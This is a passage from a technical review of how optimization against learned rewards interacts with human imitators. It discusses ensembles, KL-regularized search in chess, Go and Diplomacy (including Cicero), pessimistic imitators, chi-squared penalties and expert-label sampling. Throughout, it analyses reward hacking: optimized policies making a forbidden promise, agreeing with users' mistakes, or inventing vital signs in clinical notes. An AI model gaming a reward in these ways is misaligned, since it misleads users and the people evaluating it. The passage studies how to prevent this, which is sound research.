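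Here the errors of the imitator and the reward coincide completely, and yet this can help. If the support desk used log β as its reward with λ = 1, the best policy would be proportional to β². The forbidden promise would fall from 1% to 0.01%, below the staff's own 0.1%. The imitator makes the promise too often but still ranks it far below the honest reply, and the reward preserves that ranking. Had the imitator made the promise in 60% of chats, the same optimization would have raised it to 69%. (Xu and colleagues don't use the reward this way, because they keep updating it.)

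### Keeping the errors apart

The simplest precaution is to train the imitator and the reward model on separate data. But splitting one dataset in two only removes errors due to chance in the sample, because both halves share the same annotators, biases and gaps. In the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues used one half of the dataset for the reward models and the other half for the policy, and list-formatted answers still became more common.

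Using different people might help more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favor agreement most when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. If so, independent judges would weaken this effect, but they did not test the conjecture.

The evidence for separate pretraining is better and comes mostly from ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. By the growth rule, averaging the scores helps to the extent that the models' errors differ. If one of five models gives A a spurious bonus of 5, the average bonus is 1, and at λ = 1 the policy produces such replies 0.27% of the time. If all five models make the same error, the average bonus is still 5 and the rate is 13%.

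Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. A larger reward model evaluated the results.

| Reward | Assistant score, small members | Assistant score, large members | Best-of-64 summaries preferred to the starting policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.35 | 2.32 | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 0.04 | 2.48 | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 1.22 | 2.55 | 90.0% |

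The assistant scores come from reinforcement learning at λ = 0.025, and the summary scores come from the large members. Giving the ensemble members different pretraining helped most, particularly when they were small. But the evaluator had been trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it probably shared some of their errors. When a language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons judged the outputs, ensembles still did better than single models, but more of the reinforcement learning runs showed reward hacking.

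These experiments also used policies and reward models that were pretrained separately. In the assistant task, the policy was a PaLM 2 model and the reward models were T5 models, but half of the outputs still became lists. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test a policy and reward model that shared a network, so we can't tell from this result how much the separation helped. Christian and colleagues' findings suggest that mixing model families in an ensemble would cancel some inherited leanings, but they didn't test ensembles.

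Training several large models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ways to use less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one pretrained network and differ only in a final layer or in small added components. Such ensembles may reduce errors from fine-tuning, but their members all inherit the pretrained network's biases.

A company that already knows about a shared bias can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimization from making agreement with mistakes more common. It subtracts a fixed penalty from every agreeing reply. In the warranty example, the penalty is 0.41 points and brings the rate back from 75% to 5%. They proved this result but did not test it, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The correction needs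 a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also only restores the imitator's rate, so if the imitator agreed with false claims in 10% of chats and the staff in 5%, the corrected policy would stay at 10%.

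## Human-regularized search in chess, Go and Diplomacy

A company can't check how far its optimized assistant has moved from its staff, because it doesn't know how the staff would act in every chat. Researchers who study board games can come closer. Websites have recorded millions of human games, so a researcher can hold some back and test how well a policy predicts them. The rules also settle who won, so the final reward contains no error. (A program still has to estimate the value of an unfinished game, and that estimate can be wrong.)

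### Searching near a human imitator

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with imitators that play worse than the people they imitate. For chess, they used Maia, a set of existing networks, each trained on about 10 million online games at one skill level. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games.

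They then added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Each of its 50 trials follows a line of play from the current position. At every step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c·β·√N/(n + 1),

where Q is the move's average estimated value so far, β is the probability the imitator gives it, n is how often the search has tried it and N is the number of trials from that position. When a line reaches a new position, a network trained on the results of human games estimates who will win. The final policy plays each move in proportion to how often the search tried it.

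The constant c determines how strongly the search favors moves that humans would probably play. Grill and coauthors had shown that this kind of search approximately maximizes average value minus λ·KL(β||π), with λ close to c/√N, so a smaller c weakens the penalty.

This penalty is the reverse of the usual KL(π||β). Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice of direction critical for their purposes, but it matters for rare actions. Suppose that one move wins, all others draw, and the imitator plays the winning move once in a million times. With c = 2 and N = 49, λ is about 0.29, and the ideal policy under the search's penalty plays that move 71% of the time. Under the usual penalty with the same λ, it would play the move only 33 times in a million. In practice, the small number of trials prevents the search from finding the move, since a search with 50 trials would never try it.

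### Strength and accuracy in chess and Go

The table compares the 1900-level chess imitator and the Go imitator with the policies that search produced from them. Accuracy is how often the policy's top move matches the human's. Loss is the usual imitation loss, averaged over human moves. The score comes from 1,000 games against the imitator without search, with draws counting as half a win.

| Search setting | Chess accuracy | Chess loss | Chess score | Go accuracy | Go loss | Go score |
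|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 53.2% | 1.440 | – | 57.8% | 1.388 | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72.2% | 58.1% | 1.362 | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 79.5% | 58.3% | 1.359 | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88.0% | 58.5% | 1.362 | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92.2% | 58.1% | 1.391 | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94.4% | 57.1% | 1.478 | 96.4% |

Mild search made both imitators much stronger and slightly better at predicting people. The loss is the more informative measure because any change in it is a change in KL(τ||π). At the best chess setting, the policy was 0.022 nats per move closer to the human players than the imitator was. With c = 0.5, the policy played even better but was 0.089 nats per move further from the human players than the imitator was.

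Search also beat the imitator when both mostly played their top moves, so it did more than remove the blunders that come from sampling unlikely moves. Optimization without human data moves much further from human play. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program that learns by playing against itself, and found that they matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

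### When optimization moves an imitator toward people

The formula for π_s, the best KL-penalized policy at strength s = 1/λ, gives a simple condition for this effect. It implies that

KL(τ||π_s) = KL(τ||β) − s·E_τ[r̂] + ln E_β[exp(s·r̂)],

and its rate of change as s increases is

E_{π_s}[r̂] − E_τ[r̂].

So optimization brings the policy closer to the humans as long as it earns less reward than they do. The divergence is lowest when the two earn the same, and beyond that point further optimization increases it. (The penalty in tree search runs in the other direction, but the two give the same result when optimization is mild.)

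Chess players are trying to win, so their moves have a higher average value than those of an imitator that blunders more often. The value estimate therefore contains information about human behavior that the imitator didn't learn. If this explanation is right, search should help most where people plan well and the imitator doesn't. In the experiments, search raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for those around 1900. For the stronger group, the gain rose with thinking time, from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points when players had 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move.

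Jacob and colleagues also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The human games in their training data averaged 15.88 points, but two copies of the imitator playing together averaged 8.81. A perfect imitator would have scored about as well as the people, so most of this gap comes from imitation error. One rare blunder can greatly lower the score, since a team that makes three invalid plays loses all its points.

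With λ = 10 points per nat, two searching players averaged 15.23, close to the human average, and predicted human moves at least as well as the imitator did. With λ = 2, they averaged 21.63, well above the human average, and their accuracy at predicting human moves fell from 63.6% to 62.4%. Without a penalty, search reduced that accuracy to 25.3%. The match at λ = 10 is what we would expect from the condition above, but it may be partly luck because the condition applies to a single choice, not a whole game.

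### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is harder because winning depends on other people's cooperation. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, so an equal share of the score is 14.3%. They all reveal their orders at the same time, and in the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages.

The tree search used in chess doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed piKL. It takes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from the imitator. In each round, it weights each action by β·exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's average estimated value against the other players' choices so far. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

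At λ = 0.1, one piKL player against six imitators scored 21.1% and predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7% and predicted human orders about six points more accurately than unpenalized search, which scored 46.5%. But in Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the imitator did.

The paper proves that the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is eventually at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the reward. With scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats per turn at λ = 0.001. A limit of 1,000 nats guarantees practically nothing, so the policy probably stayed near human play for other reasons, such as choosing only among actions the imitator had proposed.

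Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, turned piKL into a training method. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself while a penalty kept it close to a fixed imitator of human play. They also replaced the single λ with a range of values. During a game, Diplodocus predicted the other players' moves by drawing λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, treating some players as sticking closely to habit and others as mostly pursuing reward. It chose its own moves with 0.0001, the weakest penalty, except on the first turn, when it used 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

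Varying λ lets the agent use the imitator with a strong penalty to predict people and with a weak one to choose actions that exploit those predictions. A designer who wants the agent itself to behave like a human can't rely on the strong penalty, because only the weak one applies to the agent's own actions.

In late 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues reported a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

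| Agent | How it was trained | Average score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the stronger penalties | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of penalties | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | To beat copies of the imitator | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% ± 3 |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games. The error margins are too wide to establish that they were better than the best humans or BRBot.

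DORA's reward was the actual score, so a misspecified reward doesn't explain its weak result. An earlier version of the method had reached superhuman strength in two-player Diplomacy, but with seven players there are many possible conventions for cooperating, and self-play can settle on ones that people don't use. The score alone doesn't identify the human conventions, so the agent has to get them from the imitator.

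Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started as a human imitator and then learned through self-play without a KL penalty. Starting from the imitator wasn't enough to preserve its accuracy at predicting human moves, which declined during training. Diplodocus-High stayed highly accurate and became much stronger.

### Cicero and negotiation

Later in 2022, the same Meta group extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe the resulting agent, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

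Cicero's imitator predicted actions from the board and the conversation. Imitation alone was brittle, because the model could learn accidental connections between what people wrote and what they did. So Cicero predicted the other players' actions with piKL, combining what people in that conversation would usually do with what would benefit them. If a player promised to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, the search could give the attack more weight. Cicero again used a smaller λ for its own actions (0.003) than for its predictions.

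The designers optimized the messages less directly. A language model trained on human conversations wrote messages to fit the moves the search planned, and filters rejected those that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would hurt Cicero's position. During the games, no opponent sent a message indicating that they thought Cicero was an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts afterward. That is some evidence of human-like behavior, but players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and people also make odd mistakes under time pressure.

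### Later work on human-like chess

In these experiments, the chess and Go imitators with search had not played people. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested Allie, a model trained on 91 million online games, against human players. Allie predicts a person's next move, how long the person will think and who will win. Its search runs an average of 50 trials, with more in positions where it predicts a person will think longer.

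In 7,483 games with 2,412 people, search made the largest difference against the strongest opponents.

| Version of Allie | Accuracy on human moves | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| Same number of trials for every move | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| More trials when people would think longer | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

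The imitator already played at about the level of weak players, so search had little to correct. Against 2500-rated players, the imitator fell 364 rating points short, and the adaptive search closed the gap. Search also improved the prediction of human moves for players rated 2300 and above. These results fit the condition that optimization moves a policy toward people only while the policy earns less reward than they do. Accuracy is an insensitive measure of this improvement, since it rose by only 0.2 points overall while performance against the strongest players rose by nearly 400 rating points.

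*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) tries to improve the predictor itself by adding explicit strategic principles, such as controlling the center, to a model of human moves, and reports a 25% improvement. This is another way to predict players' moves from their goals. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) instead trains separate models for seven skill groups. Their accuracy dropped around the middle of the game, most sharply for novices and experts, so an average error can hide large differences between groups.

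### Why the result may not carry over

If the reward is misspecified, people may earn less of it than their imitator does. In the parcel example, the staff average 3.60 stars and the imitator 3.61, because customers like the forbidden promise that the imitator makes too often. By the condition above, any amount of optimization for ratings then moves the policy further from the staff. If the company could optimize for true worth, the staff would score higher than the imitator, and a λ of about 1.1 stars per nat would reproduce their behavior exactly. (With only two replies, one number is enough to correct the whole distribution. Real conversations would leave many other errors in place.)

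A second problem arises when people aren't trying to do what the designers want. Diplomacy players often lie, so neither imitating them nor rewarding victory does much to make an agent honest. Cicero's designers had to build honesty in separately, by training the model that links messages to planned moves on conversations judged truthful and having Cicero write messages that matched the moves it intended to make. Support desk staff may likewise follow rules that they would break if they cared only about ratings.

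Even when people get more reward than their imitator, an optimized policy can become more like them on average and still do more of something they would never do. Suppose that the staff solve the customer's problem in 95% of chats and give an unhelpful answer in the other 5%. The imitator solves it in 89.9% of chats, gives an unhelpful answer in 10%, and in 0.1% makes a promise that no employee would make. A reward model gives these replies 1, 0 and 5 points respectively. Optimizing at λ = 2 cuts KL(τ||π) from 0.018 to 0.009 nats, because the policy gives fewer unhelpful answers, but it also raises the share of chats with the promise from 0.1% to 0.76%.

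In chess, a move that no human would play is harmless if it wins, and it would barely change the policy's score on a test of predicting human moves. At a support desk, the policy would still score higher than the imitator on the same test, despite responses that no human would give.

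## Repairs proposed for the imitator and for the limit on deviation

A reply that no employee would write can become common because the imitator gives it too much probability, the reward model overrates it, or both. Soft best-of-n (analyzed by Aminian and colleagues), Best-of-Poisson and clipped rewards all reduce the damage from reward errors. Other proposals change the imitator so that it never overestimates how likely people are to write a reply, or replace KL divergence with a measure that grows much faster when a rare reply becomes common.

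### An imitator that underestimates the human

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps a weighted list of models of the human, as a Bayesian imitator does, but doesn't average their predictions.

1. It ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
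3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose the support desk has two models of what its staff do when a parcel is late, and the first is exactly right.

| | Explanation | Forbidden promise | Ask the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (weight 91%) | 99.9% | 0.1% | – |
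| Second model (weight 9%) | 90% | 10% | – |
| Bayesian average | 99% | 1% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

The Bayesian average makes the promise ten times as often as the staff do, like the imitator in the original parcel example. The pessimistic imitator makes it no more often than they do, at the price of handing them about one chat in ten. (Both models stay on the list as long as α is at most 0.09.)

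Cohen and colleagues proposed using this imitator as the base for a KL limit. Their proof takes one step. If the true model of the human is among those kept, the lowest probability can't exceed the true one, so β ≤ τ for every action after every history. Multiplying over the steps of a conversation preserves the inequality. Therefore log(π/β) is at least log(π/τ) for everything π does, and averaging gives

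KL(π||β) ≥ KL(π||τ).

Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then within b nats of the human. If the human would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, so a policy at a finite KL divergence from the imitator can't do it either. This removes the weakness behind the negative theorem about Bayesian imitators. A program that predicts a sudden switch to reward-seeking makes that switch slightly more probable in a Bayesian average, but including the program in a minimum over programs can only lower the probabilities.

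With a limit of 0.43 nats, a policy that answers every chat itself can make the promise 20% of the time if the base is the Bayesian average, and 9% if it is the pessimistic imitator. The same limit relative to the staff would allow 11%. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the policy may also hand chats over, because the sum in the limit then covers only the replies that the policy writes, and giving fewer explanations offsets part of what the promise adds to that sum. In the example, a policy could make the promise in 15% of its chats while handing over about half.

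The pessimistic imitator corrects the imitator's error but not the reward's. Even a KL limit relative to the real staff lets an optimizer make the promise about a hundred times as often as they do. The pessimistic imitator would help more with a cap on the likelihood ratio. Since π ≤ M·β ≤ M·τ, the optimizer would make the promise at most 2% of the time with a cap of 20, and the total-variation term that weakened the quantilizer's cost bound would disappear.

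### What the pessimistic imitator costs

The proof requires the true model to stay on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. With a million equally weighted candidates, setting α = 10⁻⁹ limits the chance of dropping the true model to 0.1%.

A small α keeps more models on the list, so the imitator asks for help more often. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

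|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so requests must become rarer, but they can continue forever. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t would satisfy a bound of this kind and still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. For two possible replies and the values above, the bound is about 5 × 10³⁴, which is too large to limit requests during the support desk's lifetime.

In a small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the imitator performed far better than the bound guarantees. It chose restaurant features for three demanding clients of a travel agency, using 531,441 candidate models that included the correct one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit because of strange recommendations.

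The guarantee relies on a strong assumption, that the true model is among the candidates. If every candidate gives the promise a probability of at least 0.5%, the minimum is also at least 0.5%, and the guarantee fails. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person, and they leave the case of an approximately correct model to later research.

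The calculation is also intractable for a large class of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of a few trained models might be a step toward it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. An ensemble made from copies of one pretrained network seems particularly doubtful, since reward models built that way share many errors. Taking the minimum across five imitators removes nearly all of their odd replies if each imitator produces different ones, but none if they all produce the same ones.

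In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that finding a tractable approximation was an open question and that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained this way. Some related work from 2025 and 2026 applies caution to reward instead. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is pessimistic about its future reward, and *UMM-RM* combines reward models. Neither produces an imitator that underestimates the human.

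### Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm

The other kind of repair keeps an ordinary imitator and changes the limit. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π||β) = E_π[π/β] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so an action that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average.

If the imitator performs an act once in a million episodes, a chi-squared limit of 1 keeps the optimized policy from performing it in more than about 0.1% of episodes. Under that limit, the policy can still raise the average of a normally distributed reward by up to 0.94 standard deviations. A KL limit would have to be about 0.006 nats to give the same protection, and it would then allow a gain of at most 0.11 standard deviations. The chi-squared limit therefore leaves much more room for useful optimization in this case.

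It also limits the effect of errors in the reward. Let e be the proxy reward minus the true utility. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounded the effect of reward errors under best-of-n, also bounds how much any policy can raise the average error:

E_π[e] − E_β[e] ≤ √(χ²(π||β) · Var_β(e)).

A company can estimate the variance on the right by having experts score a sample of the imitator's replies, although a small sample may miss rare errors. In the parcel example, both sides equal 0.72 stars.

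A KL limit gives no comparable bound. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million reply by 1,000 points and judges everything else correctly, so its error has a standard deviation of 1. A chi-squared limit of 100 keeps the average overstatement to about 10 points. Any policy within that limit has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow an average overstatement of about 380 points.

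The difference is even larger when errors are heavy-tailed. The policy that gained 200 points with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. When only one reply in a million is garbled and open to such errors, the KL divergence needed for the same gain less than doubles, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 10 billion. Better imitation therefore does help under a chi-squared limit. But the bound is informative only if the error's variance is finite, and an error with the tail 1/t² has infinite variance.

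### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to learning from human comparisons. They put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared divergence, which makes it nearly equal to KL for small changes. If the penalty is λ times this halved divergence, the best policy satisfies

π/β = 1 + (r̂ − c)/λ,

or zero where this would be negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For rewards between 0 and R, the cap is therefore 1 + R/λ instead of exp(R/λ).

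With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the cap is 11 instead of 22,000. Under the earlier assumptions, keeping the probability of an act that the staff never perform to 0.1% would take about 405,000 demonstrated episodes instead of 810 million. The lower cap also limits good replies, so a useful reply that the imitator gives once in 10,000 chats could rise to only 0.11% of chats.

The χPO algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). It replaces log(π/β) with π/β + log(π/β), and it also clips extreme values. The logarithm corresponds to a KL penalty, which is kept because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the algorithm then can't recover the rewards from the policy.

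Huang and colleagues prove that the method's shortfall in true utility relative to any comparison policy shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how well the reference model covers that one policy. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training might produce. The theorem assumes that the class of models contains the ideal regularized policy. Its bound also includes a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R = 5, so it is more useful for identifying which data matter than for estimating how much data a company needs.

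One of their examples has four responses. The reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The last response is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then score the rare response worth 0 highest.

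For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, exact optimization under the KL penalty gives the worthless response 96% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, the worthless response appears 0.5% of the time and the decent response appears 99.4% of the time. When λ is raised to about 0.145, nearly the best value for KL here, the average is still 0.03 below that of the decent response, compared with 0.003 below for χPO. Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO with an added imitation loss, the method of Liu and colleagues, has no guarantee of this kind unless the class of models has a convexity property that language models lack.

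All of this addresses error in the reward. The comparisons come from the reference model, but the guarantee does not depend on whether that model resembles anyone.

### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

In long tasks, small changes in actions can add up to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated controller that gives insulin to diabetes patients and is rewarded by a proxy that overweights saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

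They therefore limit the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the base policy. Their main theorem says that

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in r̂)/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Gains are relative to the base policy, σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The proof applies the same Cauchy–Schwarz step to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of 0.25. A proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees nothing. (The theorem doesn't apply to the parcel example, where the higher-rated of only two replies is the worse one and the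 correlation is −1.)

Maximizing the right-hand side avoids doing worse than the base policy, since staying at the base policy gives zero, but it may bring no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for every correlation between 0 and 1, in which some policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. They also prove that almost no limit on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of limit are the same, because the whole reply counts as one action.

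The occupancy measure can't be computed directly in a large environment. Instead, a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of the base policy, and its output is used to estimate the likelihood ratio. The policy then receives a penalty that grows with this estimate.

The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best for that method. Higher is better.

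| Training on the proxy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
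| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

The evidence for limiting visited states is stronger than the evidence for chi-squared. In the glucose task, limits on actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while both limits on visited states cut the loss by about a third. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27. In the pandemic task, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL limit on states alone. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a company wouldn't have, although the theorem suggests a value.

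Like Kosoy's version of the quantilizer, this repair requires the states to contain everything that matters, and it starts from whatever base policy the designer supplies. In the traffic task, the base policy was a standard model of human driving, and the experiment measured distance from that model, not from the behavior of real drivers.

### Choosing which replies the experts check

A company could also reduce its reward model's error before optimizing. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs experts should label when the company can afford only a few labels. The company uses these labels to correct the reward model, then optimizes under the usual KL penalty.

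Let μ be the distribution from which the company draws the outputs to label, and r̂ the corrected reward. Their theorem compares the resulting policy with the one that optimizing V directly would produce, scoring both by true utility minus the KL penalty. The shortfall is at most

(1/(2λ)) · C_μ · Var_μ(V − r̂).

C_μ is the largest likelihood ratio, relative to μ, of any policy on the path between the two. The formula follows from the earlier result that a policy's shortfall on a penalized objective is λ times its KL divergence from the best policy. As the reward changes from r̂ to V, this divergence grows to at most 1/(2λ²) times the largest variance of V − r̂ under the policies along the way. Computing the variance under μ instead can understate it by a factor of at most C_μ.

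Companies often label samples from the current model. If an overrated reply occurs once in a million samples but would make up 10% of the optimized policy's output, C_μ is at least 100,000. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling instead from a distribution they call the envelope. They assume that the true and corrected rewards both lie within a certain distance of the current reward, and they consider every policy that such rewards could produce. The envelope gives each output a probability proportional to the highest that any of these policies gives it. They prove that this makes the worst-case C_μ as small as possible. To sample from the envelope, a company can draw from a policy optimized for the current reward and keep rare outputs more often than common ones.

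One test of this used trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimizing for a judge that favored agreement raised this error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's own samples, the error rate stayed above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The setting was very favorable, since there were only 116 possible question–answer pairs and each label replaced the judge's score for that pair.

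In a second experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes for a judge that rewarded completeness and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the model's own samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
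| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but barely improved quality. Another language model supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians, so the result also depends on that model's accuracy.

The theorem's ideal policy starts from the same imitator, so even perfect labels do not remove the imitator's error. In the parcel example with λ at one star per nat, optimizing for true worth would reduce the frequency of the promise to about 1 chat in 1,300. If the optimization started from the staff instead of the imitator, the frequency would be 1 in 13,000.

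### A chi-squared limit on a flawed imitator

The same is true of every chi-squared method above. As with KL, an exact copy of the imitator has a divergence of zero from it but can have an infinite divergence from the human. For the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, dividing by the human distribution gives

π/τ = (β/τ) × (1 + (r̂ − c)/λ)

wherever π is positive. The imitator's error β/τ multiplies the result as it did under KL, and only the factor that depends on the reward has changed. The next table gives the rate of the forbidden promise, using the halved chi-squared divergence so that λ has nearly the same meaning for small changes.

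| λ in stars | KL penalty, starting from the imitator | Chi-squared penalty, starting from the imitator | Chi-squared penalty, starting from the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 5.8% | 0.58% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 13% | 1.3% |

Using the chi-squared divergence greatly reduces the damage from the inflated rating, but the promise is still ten times as common as it would be if the company could start from its staff. A fixed limit on the divergence somewhat reduces the effect of the imitator's error. With a limit of 1, the promise's frequency can reach 11% starting from the imitator and 3.3% starting from the staff.

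The two kinds of repair can work together. If β never exceeds τ, then π/β is never smaller than π/τ, so a chi-squared limit relative to the pessimistic imitator also holds relative to the human. In the two-model example, a limit of 1 would limit the promise to 3.1% for a policy that answers every chat itself. This combination is an inference from the separate results, and it would still require an imitator whose probabilities never exceed the staff's.
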